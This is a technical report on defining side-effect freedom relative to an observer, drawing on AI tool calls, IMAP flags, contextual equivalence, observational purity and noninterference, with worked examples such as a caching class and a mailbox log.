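# Defining side-effect freedom relative to an observer: noninterference and observational purity

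## What a side effect is, and who can see it

A side effect is anything an operation changes or reveals besides the result it returns. A function that adds two numbers and returns the sum has no side effects. If it also writes a line to a file, that line is a side effect. When an operation has no side effects, programmers can run it twice, or skip it when nobody needs the result, without changing the rest of the system.

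Almost every real operation changes something. A lookup that keeps a copy of its result for next time (a cache) changes the computer's memory. Programmers usually still call the lookup harmless, because the program that requested it cannot detect the copy. But someone who reads the server's request log may notice the lookup immediately. The claim that an operation has no side effects is therefore incomplete unless it specifies an observer, meaning a party with a defined view of the system and a defined set of actions it can take there. Two bodies of theory make the claim precise. Observational purity, from programming language research, concerns operations that change stored data, but only in ways the calling code cannot detect. Noninterference, from computer security, concerns actions by one party that do not affect what another party sees.

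### Tool calls, state and histories

A language model by itself only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the model lists the steps and the user carries them out, such as opening the calendar and sending the email. An AI agent is a program, built around a model, that can take such steps itself through tool calls. A tool call consists of a request that the agent sends to a program or service, with arguments that specify the details, and the response.

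Many applications make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits when they announced the current version on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In their sample call, the application names a tool, `search`, and passes one argument, `q`, with the value "otters"; the rest of the request gives the protocol version and identifies the application. The specification lets the model discover and call tools on its own, based on the conversation, but recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

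The state of a system is everything it stores at one moment that could affect its later behaviour. The specification's example is a shopping basket. One call creates the basket and returns an identifier, later calls pass the identifier back, and the server looks up the contents each time. Those contents are state because the answers to later calls depend on them. The July version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed sessions, so each request now stands alone. As its maintainers point out, this does not make applications stateless, and the basket in the example still persists between calls.

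An action is anything a party does to the system, such as a tool call by the agent or a click by a user. An output is whatever the system shows a party in return. A history is a sequence of actions in the order they happened. In a simple system, the starting state and the history determine every output.

With these words it is possible to pull apart two things that a call does. Its answer is the output that goes back to the caller. Its effect is the difference it makes to the state. Either can occur without the other: a calculator tool gives an answer and has no effect, while a request to send an email may time out after the email has gone, so that the effect has happened and the caller has no answer. (The "side" in "side effect" misleads a little here. Programmers use the term for intended effects too, and the email that goes out counts as a side effect of the call that sends it.)

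### A mailbox and its log

A mailbox has three unread messages, including message 7, and its server's access log has 41 lines. An agent has two tools. The call `read_message(7)` returns the text of message 7, clears its unread flag and adds a line to the log. The call `peek_message(7)` returns the same text and adds the same line to the log, but leaves the flag unchanged.

Three parties can observe the mailbox. The agent sees only the responses to its own calls. The mailbox owner sees the inbox, where unread messages appear in bold, but cannot see the log. The mail provider runs the server and can inspect everything on it, including the flags and the log.

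| Observer | Before the call | After `read_message(7)` | After `peek_message(7)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | nothing yet | text of message 7 | text of message 7 |
| Mailbox owner | 3 unread messages | 2 unread messages | 3 unread messages |
| Mail provider | 3 unread messages, 41 log lines | 2 unread messages, 42 log lines | 3 unread messages, 42 log lines |

Both calls look like "just reading", and to the agent they are the same. The owner notices `read_message(7)`, and this matters because an owner who relies on bold type to find new mail may never open message 7. The provider notices both calls. It can't tell from the log alone which one the agent made, but it can tell from the flag.

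Real email has the same pair of operations. *Internet Message Access Protocol (IMAP)* (Melnikov and Leiba, 2021) defines the standard that lets mail programs work with messages on a server. A program can fetch a whole message by asking for `BODY[]`, and the server then sets a flag called `\Seen` on the message, the opposite of the unread flag in the example. Asking for `BODY.PEEK[]` returns the same content without setting `\Seen`. When a fetch changes the flags, an IMAP server should report the new flags together with the text, so a mail program can learn of the effect from the response, whereas the agent in the example gets only the text.

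*Fetching emails via imap without setting the "\Seen" flag (BODY.PEEK)* (Di Rocco, 2019), a post to the mailing list of the download tool curl, describes an attempt to fetch recent mail without marking it as read. Whatever URL Di Rocco gave it, curl sent the plain `BODY` form, which marks messages as read. According to Microsoft's documentation, Outlook does not fetch messages with that form and can use the `PEEK` form, which leaves them unread. Two programs that download the same mail can therefore leave different messages marked as read.

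IMAP also has a command, EXAMINE, that opens an entire mailbox as read-only and rules out any change to its permanent state, including state that belongs to a single user. The ordinary command, SELECT, can also open a mailbox as read-only, but some of these mailboxes may still let users change permanent state of their own, such as a record of which newsgroup messages they have read. In that case, "read-only" means just that a user can't change what other users see. Neither rule stops the server from writing to its own log, because both apply only to the mailbox.

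### A definition with an observer in it

The mailbox suggests the following definition, which serves as a template for more exact ones:

A call is side-effect-free for an observer if the observer cannot run any experiment that distinguishes a history containing the call from the same history without it.

An experiment here is any series of actions that the observer can take, along with whatever it sees while taking them. To write the definition out, let $c$ be the call, $h$ the actions before it and $k$ the actions after it, including the observer's own. Let $O(x)$ stand for everything that the observer sees in the course of history $x$, leaving out the answer to $c$. Then $c$ is side-effect-free for that observer if

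$$O(h\,c\,k) = O(h\,k) \quad \text{for all } h \text{ and } k.$$

Researchers in computer security call the step from $h\,c\,k$ to $h\,k$, in which they delete an action from the history, purging.

One experiment can refute the claim. Let $c$ be `read_message(7)`, let $h$ be empty, and let $k$ consist of the owner opening the inbox. The owner sees two bold messages with the call and three without it. Proving the claim requires an argument that covers every experiment. For `peek_message(7)` and the owner, the argument is short, because the call changes only the log and nothing the owner can ever see depends on the log.

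The formula compares what happens after every possible history $h$. If the owner has already opened message 7, then `read_message(7)` has no flag to clear and the owner notices nothing. The call still fails the definition, because the owner does notice in a history where message 7 is unread.

The definition also leaves out the answer. An agent that has just received the text of message 7 knows that it made the call, so if the answer counted, no call that returned anything could be side-effect-free for its own caller. The later actions $k$ are the same on both sides so that the effects of what the agent does with the answer don't count as effects of the call. If message 7 asks for an invoice and the agent sends one after reading it, the sending is a separate action with its own effects. Anyone worried about what an agent will do with the things it reads needs a further guarantee, since this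 one doesn't cover influence that travels through the answer.

The template does not specify what the observer sees, what it can do, or how long it watches. Whether a call counts as side-effect free can depend on any of these.

What an observer sees may depend on a setting. In June 2023, a US federal agency discovered that intruders were reading its email. They had used a Microsoft key to forge the tokens that identify users. The agency detected them through `MailItemsAccessed` log entries, which record each access to items in a mailbox and showed an application that did not normally open mailboxes there. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, says the two agencies knew of no other log or event that would have revealed the intrusion. It urges organisations to turn on a premium tier of logging,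 which requires a particular level of licence. As far as the two agencies could tell, only customers with these log entries could have detected the reading. Even with the entries, the affected agency had to know what normal activity looked like to recognise the unusual ones.

Whether a call is side-effect-free depends just as much on what the observer can do. With only the two tools above, the agent cannot detect that `read_message(7)` cleared a flag, because both tools return the text of a message and the text does not depend on the flag. By the definition, the call is side-effect-free for the agent. Suppose the agent also has a third tool, `count_unread()`, which returns 2 after `read_message(7)` but would have returned 3 without that call. The call is then no longer side-effect-free for the agent, although the call itself has not changed. IMAP's search for `UNSEEN` messages, which finds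 those without the `\Seen` flag, is a close counterpart to `count_unread()`.

A side effect can become visible to an observer long after the action that caused it. Suppose the server archives messages thirty days after somebody reads them, and `read_message` then returns an error. An agent with the original two tools would notice nothing for a month and then find message 7 gone. A trace can also disappear. US government rules, which CISA and FBI cite, require federal agencies to keep Microsoft audit logs for at least twelve months in active storage and another eighteen in cold storage. An auditor who first looks in the third year may find no record that anyone read the mail.

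### Calls that run because they seem harmless

Software that runs agents already acts on claims of this kind. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say an application may skip the confirmation dialog for a tool labeled "read-only". According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT by default asks the user to confirm any call that writes, respects the read-only label, and treats a tool without the label as one that writes. If `read_message` had that label, an application could clear the owner's unread flags without asking.

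Retries raise a similar problem. When a call times out, the agent cannot tell from the missing answer whether the effect took place. The protocol has another label for tools that an application can safely call again. If a first `peek_message(7)` reached the server and only its answer was lost, a second call leaves 43 lines in the log, so the provider sees two visits even though the owner sees no change.

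Lime, a small agent program, has a plan mode in which the agent works out what to do before doing it. This mode always permits read-only tools, and calls to them actually run while the plan is still provisional, though a user may take this stage for a rehearsal.

A developer complained on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Action Confirmation for Read only tool*, that ChatGPT kept asking for confirmation even though every tool in the app was read-only. The reply was that the read-only label does not automatically exempt a tool from confirmation, because a tool that only reads can still leak data to the server behind it. For example, whoever runs a search service can learn from a query that somebody is interested in otters. By contrast, the everyday setting in Open WebUI's *Approvals, plan mode, and review* lets an agent search the web and open web addresses without asking, with the assurance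 that nothing changes on disk until the user agrees. That assurance covers the user's disk, but the operator of each website the agent opens can still find the visit in the site's server log.

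## Observational equivalence: when no program can tell the difference

The template in the previous section depends on whether any experiment could expose a call. When the observer is a program, the experiments are exactly the programs that someone could write around the call.

A context $C[\ ]$ is a program with a gap in it, and filling the gap with a piece of code $M$ gives a complete program $C[M]$. Two pieces of code $M$ and $N$ are contextually equivalent (or observationally equivalent) if, for every context $C$, the programs $C[M]$ and $C[N]$ give the same observable result. This is written

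$$M \cong N.$$

In *Contextual Equivalence in Higher-Order Typed Languages*, Pitts compares the idea to Leibniz's principle that two mathematical objects are equal if no test distinguishes them. The first known use in computer science is in James Morris's 1968 doctoral thesis, *Lambda Calculus Models of Programming Languages*. Morris worked with the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which everything is a function. According to *Equivalence in functional languages with effects* (Mason and Talcott, 1991), Gordon Plotkin extended the idea in 1975 to the version of the calculus that computes a function's argument before running the function, as most programming languages do.

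The definition leaves open what counts as a complete program and which results are observable. It is often enough to observe only whether the program finishes, as Pitts does in *Operational Semantics and Program Equivalence*. If $C[M]$ returns `true` and $C[N]$ returns `false`, a larger context can stop when the answer is `true` and loop forever otherwise, so the program with $M$ finishes and the program with $N$ does not. Mason and Talcott prove that a difference in answers can be turned into a difference in termination in this way for a language with modifiable memory, using contexts that compare an answer with a known value and run into an error in one of the two cases.

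Observing only whether a program finishes requires a language in which programs can test their answers and can fail to finish. If every program finishes, termination can't distinguish between programs, so the definition has to use an answer instead. A program that makes random choices may finish on only some runs, so a single yes or no is too coarse.

Contextual equivalence is a congruence, meaning that if $M \cong N$ then $C[M] \cong C[N]$ for every context $C$. This holds because putting $C[M]$ in a further context $D$ is the same as putting $M$ in the context $D[C[\ ]]$, which the definition already covers. Comparing only final answers would not give a congruence. The programs `x := 1; return 0` and `return 0` return the same answer, but a larger program that reads `x` afterwards can give different answers depending on which one it contains.

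### The removal test

Let `call` be a call whose answer the program throws away, and let `rest` be whatever the program does next. The call is side-effect-free for a class of contexts $\mathcal{K}$ if

$$C[\texttt{call; rest}] \ \text{ and } \ C[\texttt{rest}] \ \text{ give the same result for every } C \in \mathcal{K} \text{ and every } \texttt{rest}.$$

This is the earlier template, $O(h\,c\,k) = O(h\,k)$, applied to programs. Here $h$ is what the context does before the gap, and $k$ is `rest` together with the remainder of the context. A context can also put the gap inside a loop, so that the call runs many times. The template still works for runs that finish, because such a run contains finitely many copies of the call and we can delete them one by one.

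Congruence shortens the test. Write `skip` for the command that does nothing. If `call` $\cong$ `skip`, then `call; rest` $\cong$ `skip; rest`, which behaves exactly like `rest`. In the other direction, choosing `skip` as the `rest` gives back `call` $\cong$ `skip`. So a call passes the removal test just when it is equivalent to doing nothing, provided that the class includes the contexts that put more code after the gap. (If termination is observable, a call that hangs fails the test even if it changes nothing, since `rest` never gets to run.)

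The class $\mathcal{K}$ is the observer. In the mailbox example, adding the tool `count_unread` enlarges the class of programs that the agent can run, and some of the new programs reveal the side effect of `read_message(7)`. The mail provider corresponds to a class of programs that can read the log, and relative to that class `peek_message(7)` has a side effect too.

### What richer contexts reveal

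In a sequential language with unbounded integers, the code `x := x+1; x := x-1` is equivalent to `skip`, because no other code runs between the two assignments. The equivalence fails if contexts may run a second thread at the same time. Suppose `x` starts at 5. If the second thread reads `x` between the two assignments, it gets 6, which it could never read alongside `skip`. The final value of `x` can also differ. If the second thread instead sets `x` to 0 between the two assignments, `x` ends at −1, whereas alongside `skip` it would end at 0.

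Ordinary programs also can't detect the creation of an object that is never used. Mason and Talcott prove that, in their language, a program is equivalent to the same program with extra memory cells that it never refers to. Their language lets a program test whether two cells are the same cell, but gives it no access to their numerical addresses. In a language with pointer arithmetic, a context could create one object before the gap and one after it, and subtract their addresses. If the system allocates memory in order, the difference shows whether the code in the gap created an object. A context could detect this more directly by calling a function that returns the number of live objects.

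Pitts gives a subtler pair, in which the context must hand something back. The functions `f` and `g` each own two private memory cells, take a cell as their argument and return a cell:

- `f` owns `a` and `b`. It returns `b` if its argument is `a`, and otherwise returns `a`.
- `g` owns `c` and `d`. It returns `d` if its argument is `d`, and otherwise returns `c`.

A context can distinguish `f` from `g` by passing the result of a first call back in as the argument of a second. Given a cell from outside, `f` returns `a` and `g` returns `c`, which look alike because both are fresh private cells. On the second call, `f` returns `b`, a different cell, while `g` returns `c` again. Comparing the two results therefore gives `false` for `f` and `true` for `g`. Testing each function on every argument that an outsider could construct independently would have missed this difference.

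### Fixed questions and interacting systems

Sometimes the observer is better described by a list of questions than by a class of programs. In *On Observational Equivalence and Algebraic Specification*, Sannella and Tarlecki (1987) fix a set $\Phi$ of logical statements and call two systems $A$ and $B$ equivalent if every statement in $\Phi$ is true of both or false of both. Their example stores collections of natural numbers in two ways, as sets and as lists. Both offer an empty collection, an operation that adds a number and a test of whether a number is present. Adding 3 twice leaves two entries in the list but one in the set. Both still give the same answer to every membership question, so they are equivalent for an observer who can ask only those questions. An operation that returned the number of entries would distinguish them.

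Adding questions to $\Phi$ can separate more systems but never fewer, which later gives a way to order observers by strength. Sannella and Tarlecki note that adding negations and combinations of existing questions leaves the equivalence unchanged. For example, anyone who can ask whether 3 is present and whether 5 is present can already work out whether exactly one of them is. Their framework also admits questions that no single computation can settle, such as whether every element of an infinite collection has a larger one. A mathematician studying the system with such questions may see differences that no user could find by running it.

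A server that keeps exchanging messages with its users has no final answer to compare. One option is to compare traces, the sequences of actions that a system can go through. Two systems are trace equivalent if they have the same set of traces, but they can still differ in when a choice between later actions disappears.

Suppose a user can either archive or delete message 7 in a queue, and can do nothing further with it after that. Calling `preview(7)` shows the message, but also makes the server assign it at random to one of two workers, one that can only archive messages and one that can only delete them. The possible continuations are "archive" and "delete" with or without the preview, so the call passes the removal test when we compare traces. But deleting the message always worked before the preview, and afterwards it sometimes fails.

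Bisimulation detects this by comparing systems step by step. A relation between states is a bisimulation if, whenever it relates $P$ and $Q$ and $P$ can take an action to become $P'$, $Q$ can take the same action to become some $Q'$ that the relation pairs with $P'$. The same must hold with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged. A message that nobody has previewed allows deletion, but a message with the archive-only worker does not, so no bisimulation can relate those two states and `preview(7)` fails this test.

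Pitts, in *Operationally-Based Theories of Program Equivalence*, traces bisimulation to work by David Park in 1981 and Robin Milner in 1989. It is the traditional way to compare processes in the pi-calculus, a small language for communicating processes. Sabel and Schmidt-Schauß (2014), in *Contextual Equivalence for the Pi-Calculus that can Stop*, contrast this tradition with the usual approach elsewhere, which is to observe termination in every context. The two approaches can give different results because bisimulation sometimes distinguishes processes that no user could tell apart. For example, if two servers make the same hidden choice one step apart, and the choice affects nothing until later, bisimulation can distinguish them even though no run would reveal the difference.

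### When a whole language counts as pure

Programmers also apply the idea of side-effect freedom to entire languages. They call Haskell "purely functional" but not Scheme or Standard ML, although programs in all three can read input and write output. *What is a purely functional language?* (Sabry, 1998) examines what the label could mean by eliminating candidate definitions. Sabry starts from a small language that everyone would accept as pure, with only functions, numbers and addition, and adds a hidden counter that starts at 0. The expression `inc` returns the counter's value and then raises it by one, while `read` returns the value without changing it. Any proposed definition of purity should exclude this extended language.

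One proposal is that a language is pure if a function call always equals the function's body with the argument's text in place of the parameter. The extended language satisfies this because it runs calls by making that substitution. With `double(x) = x + x`, the call `double(inc)` becomes `inc + inc`, so both give 0 + 1 = 1. Another proposal is confluence, meaning that simplifying a program in different orders always leads to the same answer. The extended language satisfies this too, because its rules let only the next operation in line access the counter. Sabry simplifies `(inc + read) + (inc + inc)` in four different orders and gets 4 each time.

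A third definition seems more promising: an addition to a language is impure if it breaks an equivalence between pure programs. The counter is impure by this definition. In the pure language, `x + y` and `y + x` are observationally equivalent, but with the counter, a context that puts `inc` for `x` and `read` for `y` gets 0 + 1 = 1 from the first and 0 + 0 = 0 from the second. Sabry rejects the definition using parallel-or, a standard example that goes back to Plotkin. Parallel-or returns `true` as soon as either of its arguments turns out true, even if computing the other never finishes. It changes nothing and always gives the same answer, so it seems as pure as addition.

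Suppose two programs each test an operation supplied by the context. They check that it returns `true` when one argument is `true` and the other never finishes, whichever argument comes first, and that it returns `false` when both arguments are `false`. If the operation passes, one program returns 1 and the other returns 2. If it fails, both run forever. No operation in the original language passes, so the programs are equivalent there. Adding parallel-or makes them distinguishable, because it passes. A new language feature can therefore break equivalences just by letting contexts test programs in ways they couldn't before.

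Two further candidates, referential transparency and independence of evaluation order, have no agreed definitions, and Sabry sets them aside.

Sabry's own definition compares three ways a language can pass arguments to functions. Call-by-value computes the argument once, before the function starts. Call-by-name computes it again at every use, and call-by-need computes it at the first use and keeps the result. A language is purely functional if it includes the simply typed lambda calculus (a basic language of typed functions) without changing how its programs behave, and if all three methods agree whenever they produce an answer. A language with the counter fails this test because call-by-name gives 1 for `double(inc)`, as above, whereas the other two methods run `inc` once and give 0 + 0 = 0.

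Requiring evaluation methods such as call-by-value and call-by-name to agree is close to applying a removal test to every expression at once. Suppose a function ignores its argument and returns `read`. Given `inc` as the argument, call-by-value runs it and returns 1, while call-by-name drops it and returns 0. If the methods always agree, dropping an unused argument or computing an argument twice has no visible effect.

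Haskell passes because its expressions for input and output only describe effects. Functions can copy or discard these descriptions freely before a conceptually separate stage performs the effects. A language can therefore be pure in Sabry's sense even if its programs have effects such as sending email. The definition also ignores programs that hang or crash, so it would let a compiler discard an argument whose evaluation never finishes. The removal test forbids this when termination is observable. Sabry acknowledges the practical drawback that the definition needs three implementations of one language, and designing them can involve decisions that determine whether the language counts as pure.

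### Proving equivalence for every context

A proof of equivalence has to cover infinitely many contexts, but Pitts identifies a deeper obstacle to the natural method, induction on the structure of programs. Such an induction would prove that a program terminates by using the termination of its parts. To run "let `x` be the result of `e1` in `e2`", the computer first runs `e1` and then puts the result in place of `x` in `e2`. The code it runs next is not a part of the original program, so the induction doesn't cover it.

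Equivalence is easier to establish when there are fewer contexts to test. Milner (1977), in *Fully abstract models of typed λ-calculi*, showed that for a purely functional language it is enough to apply the two pieces of code to arguments and compare the outcomes. Mason and Talcott proved a similar result for a language with memory. There, it is enough to test contexts where the code in the gap runs next, with every possible content of memory and every possible value for the code's variables. Both results still leave infinitely many tests.

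Relational proofs use an invariant instead of the tests. One of Pitts's examples is a pair of functions that keep a running total. The first stores the total in a private cell `a` and returns it. The second stores the negative of the total in a private cell `b` and returns $-b$. The relation $b = -a$ holds at the start because both cells contain 0. A call with argument $x$ changes $a$ to $a + x$ and $b$ to $b - x$, which equals $-(a + x)$, so the relation still holds and the two functions return the same number. A context can reach the cells only through such calls, so no context can distinguish the functions.

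The last step, that no context reaches the cells in another way, needs its own proof. The general justification is a theorem by Andrew Gordon and Søren Lassen, which Pitts reports. Contextual equivalence is the largest relation between pieces of code that is preserved by every way of building programs and never pairs a program that can return `true` with one that can't. So to prove two pieces of code equivalent, it is enough to find one relation with these properties that contains the pair. Pitts considers such relations more useful than reduced contexts for proving general laws, but harder to extend to new language features. Pitts's *Reasoning about Local Variables with Operationally-Based Logical Relations* constructs a relation that can be used to prove every true equivalence in languages with local variables.

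In *Reading, Writing and Relations*, Benton, Kennedy and colleagues (2006) use relations to define what it means for code not to read or not to write a variable. They want a definition that depends only on starting and final values. Under the obvious definition, which looks for read and write operations during the run, `x := x+1; x := x-1` writes `x` twice, although it has no effect in a sequential program.

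Consider commands that always finish and act on two whole-number variables, $X$ and $Y$. Let $R$ be a relation between values of $X$. A command preserves $R$ if, whenever it runs from two states with equal values of $Y$ and values of $X$ related by $R$, the two final states also have equal values of $Y$ and values of $X$ related by $R$. The table gives the central result, where $g$ and $k$ are arbitrary functions.

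| Property of the command | Final values of $X$ and $Y$ | Relations that the command preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Does not write $X$ | $X$ and $g(X, Y)$ | every $R$ that relates values only to themselves |
| Does not read $X$ | $X$ or $k(Y)$, depending only on $Y$; and $g(Y)$ | every $R$ that relates each value at least to itself |
| Neither reads nor writes $X$ | $X$ and $g(Y)$ | every $R$ |

The entry for "does not read" is the awkward one because a command that does nothing surely doesn't read $X$, yet the final value of $X$ depends on its starting value. The definition therefore has to allow a command either to leave $X$ alone or to overwrite it with a value independent of its starting value. *A Monadic Framework for Relational Verification* (2017) notes the same problem and concludes that one cannot describe what a command may read without also mentioning what it may write.

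To prove the last row, suppose a command preserves every $R$, including the one that relates only $m$ to $n$. If one run starts with $X = m$ and the other with $X = n$, the final values of $X$ must again be $m$ and $n$, since this $R$ contains no other pair. The command therefore leaves $X$ unchanged. The final values of $Y$ must be equal even if $m$ and $n$ differ, so $Y$ does not depend on $X$. Since $m$ and $n$ can be any numbers, this gives the middle column. Conversely, a command that leaves $X$ unchanged and computes $Y$ without using $X$ preserves every $R$.

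Benton and colleagues extend this to a small language with functions, in which a type records which variables a computation may read and write. The removal test becomes the rule that a program may drop a computation that writes nothing if it never uses the result. To prove the rule, let $s$ be the state before the computation, and choose the relation that contains only the pair $(s, s)$. A computation that only reads preserves this relation, so it must finish in state $s$, and the rest of the program starts in the same state as it would if the computation were removed. Benton and colleagues verified the main results with the proof checker Coq. Every program in their language finishes, so they observe a final `true` or `false` instead of termination.

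The rule covers every context that respects the declared reads and writes, without examining any of them. The restriction to sequential programs is essential because the definitions ignore intermediate values, which a concurrent thread can read. The method also misses some true equivalences. Its mathematical model includes an operation that runs a computation, keeps the answer and restores the old state. No program in the language can do this, so the model distinguishes some pieces of code that no real program can tell apart.

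A sequel, *Relational Semantics for Effect-Based Program Transformations with Dynamic Allocation* (Benton, Kennedy and colleagues, 2007), adds the creation of new memory cells. A function that adds three numbers may create a cell for an intermediate sum, and the analysis still classifies it as pure because nothing outside the function can refer to the cell. Cells that survive from one call to the next are harder to handle. A function that caches its last result has the same declared effects as one that returns the argument of the previous call. Because callers can detect the second function's memory, the analysis has to treat both functions as impure, even though callers cannot detect the cache.

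## Observational purity: hidden changes that callers cannot detect

An assertion such as `assert balance >= 0` tests a condition when the program reaches that line and reports an error if the condition is false. Many teams switch assertions on for testing and off for release, so an assertion must not change what the program does. Otherwise the released program would behave differently from the one the team tested.

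This is hard to ensure when an assertion calls one of the program's own methods (functions that belong to a class of objects). Such a method may update a cache, or move an item to the front of a list when looking it up. *Allowing State Changes in Specifications* (Barnett, Naumann and colleagues, 2006) describes how existing tools dealt with the problem. ESC/Java, a checker for Java programs, allowed no method calls in assertions. JML, a notation for specifying Java code, allowed only methods that provably had no side effects. Eiffel programmers were asked to avoid side effects in assertions, but the language did not enforce this.

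Barnett and colleagues wanted to admit methods whose changes callers cannot detect, and called them observationally pure. Their criterion for a condition $Q$ that calls such a method is

$$\texttt{assert } Q \;\cong\; \texttt{skip}.$$

This is the removal test from the previous section, with the assertion in place of the call. The equivalence must be a congruence, so that the assertion can be removed from any surrounding program. Equivalent code must also satisfy the same specifications.

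The criterion covers only runs that finish. In this theory, a failing assertion has no outcome, and equivalence compares two pieces of code only when both have outcomes. An assertion that always fails therefore counts as equivalent to `skip`, although nobody would want to ignore it.

### Methods that only create new objects

Barnett and colleagues describe the program's memory as a heap, meaning all the objects that exist at one moment together with the contents of their fields. They write $E, h \to v, k$ when running the expression $E$ from heap $h$ gives the value $v$ and leaves heap $k$. The expression is weakly pure if, for all $h$, $v$ and $k$,

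$$E, h \to v, k \quad \text{implies} \quad k|_h = h,$$

where $k|_h$ is the part of $k$ that consists of objects already present in $h$. A weakly pure expression may create objects, but it leaves every existing object as it was. For example, a method that returns two numbers at once may create a pair to hold them.

After an assertion calls such a method, the new objects may still be in memory, so the final heap may differ from the one `skip` leaves. Barnett and colleagues therefore write $h \approx h'$ if the heaps $h$ and $h'$ differ only in object addresses and garbage (objects the program can no longer reach). Two commands are equivalent if, whenever they start from heaps that match in this sense and both finish, the final heaps match too.

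With this equivalence, the criterion holds for every weakly pure method $f$. Suppose one run executes `assert f(x)` from $h$ and ends in $k$, while another executes `skip` from an equivalent heap $h'$. The objects that existed in $h$ are unchanged in $k$. The new objects are garbage, because the assertion discards the result of $f$ and no old object points to them. Hence $k \approx h \approx h'$.

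As with the unused memory cells in the previous section, the argument fails if programs can compare numerical addresses or count objects. Specifications must not do so either. If one required an even number of objects in memory, running the assertion could change whether the specification holds.

### A class that remembers its answers

The main example of Barnett and colleagues is a class `C` that stores the results of a slow computation:

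```
class C:
    private t = empty table

    f(x):
        if t has no entry for x:
            t[x] = expensive(x)
        return t[x]
```

Suppose `expensive(3)` is 9 and the table is empty. The call `f(3)` returns 9 and adds the entry 3 → 9 to the table. The table existed before the call, so `f` is not weakly pure.

One could try to repair the definition by ignoring the private fields of `C`. Write $h \sim_C h'$ if the heaps look the same to code outside the class, and call a method pure if the heap after the call looks the same as the heap before it. Then `f` passes, and `assert f(3) = 9` is equivalent to `skip`. However, this equivalence is not a congruence. Suppose somebody adds a method to the class:

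```
    leak():
        return number of entries in t
```

If the table starts empty, `assert f(3) = 9; y := leak()` sets `y` to 1, whereas `skip; y := leak()` sets it to 0. The tool `count_unread` exposed a hidden change in the mailbox in the same way.

Congruence fails even without `leak`, which publishes something private. Two heaps that differ only in their private table look the same from outside, even if the table maps 3 to 9 in one heap and 3 to 10 in the other. But after `y := f(3)`, `y` is 9 in one and 10 in the other, and outside code can read `y`, so the command is not equivalent to itself. Since `skip` is equivalent to itself, a congruence would also have to make `y := f(3); skip` equivalent to itself, and it is not.

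No run produces the table with 10 in it, because `f` stores only correct values. The proposed definition still allows that table because it does not restrict what the private fields contain.

### Simulation relations

The repair is to compare only heaps whose hidden parts are in order. Barnett and colleagues use a simulation relation $R$ between heaps, which must be transitive and meet three conditions:

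- If $h \mathrel{R} k$, the relation still holds after garbage collection or a change of addresses in either heap.
- If $h \mathrel{R} k$, then $h \sim_C k$, so the two heaps look the same from outside the class.
- Every method of `C` preserves $R$. Given the same arguments in related heaps, it returns matching values and leaves related heaps.

For the caching class, let $h \mathrel{R} h'$ hold if the heaps look the same from outside and, in both, every entry in the table satisfies `t[x] = expensive(x)`. This excludes the table that maps 3 to 10. It still allows one table to be empty and the other full, and `f` returns `expensive(x)` in both cases.

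An expression $E$ is observationally pure outside `C` if some simulation relation $R$ exists such that

$$E, h \to v, k \quad \text{implies} \quad k \mathrel{R} h.$$

The method `f` qualifies because it changes only the table and adds only correct entries. (The code that creates objects of the class has to establish the relation at the start, which an empty table does.)

Barnett and colleagues prove that if $Q$ is observationally pure outside `C`, then replacing `assert Q` with `skip` in any program context outside `C` makes no difference that outside code can detect. The proof starts with related heaps $h \mathrel{R} h'$ and an execution of the assertion that takes $h$ to $k$. Purity gives $k \mathrel{R} h$, and transitivity then gives $k \mathrel{R} h'$. Since `skip` leaves $h'$ unchanged, the two commands end in related heaps. The methods of `C` preserve $R$, and other code can reach the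 hidden data only through those methods, so the rest of the program also preserves $R$, and outside code cannot distinguish related heaps.

If `leak` belongs to the class, no $R$ works. Purity would require $k \mathrel{R} h$ for the heaps before and after `f(3)` adds its entry, but `leak` returns different numbers on those two heaps, so it does not preserve $R$.

The proof also assumes that outside code has no other way to reach the table. Declaring the field private does not guarantee this, because a method could return a reference to the table, which the caller could then inspect or change. Barnett and colleagues rely on existing disciplines for controlling such references. The theorem does not cover code inside `C`, because that code can read the table directly.

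### Why purity depends on the whole class

A programmer can establish that a method is weakly pure by examining only that method and any versions of it in subclasses, but observational purity depends on every method that shares the hidden fields. Adding `leak` makes `f` impure without changing the code of `f`. A method that reveals nothing directly can also make `f` impure if it fails to keep the cache up to date.

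*Observational Purity and Encapsulation* (Naumann, 2005) gives an example of hidden changes that callers cannot detect. An object stores a factor, and its method `memoProd(n)` returns the factor times `n` in a newly created object. The method also saves the last `n` and the last product. Another method, `set`, changes the factor and clears the saved `n`.

Suppose a programmer forgets the clearing step. With factor 2, `memoProd(5)` returns 10 and caches it. After `set` changes the factor to 3, a second `memoProd(5)` returns the cached 10. Without the first call, the second would have returned 15. A call that was safe to put in an assertion now changes the program's results, and the mistake is in a different method.

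Naumann's way of proving purity is to find a simpler partner for the method. Here the partner is `pureProd`, which computes the product afresh every time and changes no existing object. If a method is equivalent to a weakly pure one from outside the class, then it is observationally pure, provided that the partner finishes whenever the method does. (Naumann writes "strongly pure" for what this report calls weakly pure. The abstract of the journal version, *Observational purity and encapsulation* (2007), uses "weakly pure".)

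A method that runs forever is weakly pure by definition, because it never finishes with a changed heap. It is also equivalent to every other method, because equivalence compares only runs that finish. Without the condition about finishing, a method that overwrites public data could be paired with it and count as observationally pure.

If a simulation relation connects the method to its partner, Naumann also shows the stronger result that the assertion can be removed from every outside context, once the program has set up the hidden state properly. Naumann leaves open whether every observationally pure method has such a partner. A candidate is easy to describe mathematically, but some program in the language must compute it, and the relation between it and the method must also work for all the other methods in the class.

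### Treating the cache as a secret

Inventing a simulation relation for each class would be a lot to ask of programmers. Barnett and colleagues observe that the relation usually has a standard form:

$$h \mathrel{R} h' \quad \text{if and only if} \quad h \doteq h' \text{ and } I(h) \text{ and } I(h').$$

Here $h \doteq h'$ means that the heaps agree on all fields except those that the supposedly pure methods write. $I$ is the invariant of the class, a condition that its objects always satisfy. In the example, the invariant is that every table entry is correct.

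If the fields that those methods write are marked secret and all others open, requiring every method to preserve $\doteq$ amounts to noninterference, the security guarantee that secret data do not affect what an outsider sees. This is the termination-insensitive form, which ignores whether a run finishes. Programs that check for leaks of passwords or keys can therefore check purity too. They can also verify that a method writes no open fields, because they already need this check for code that runs only when a secret condition is true.

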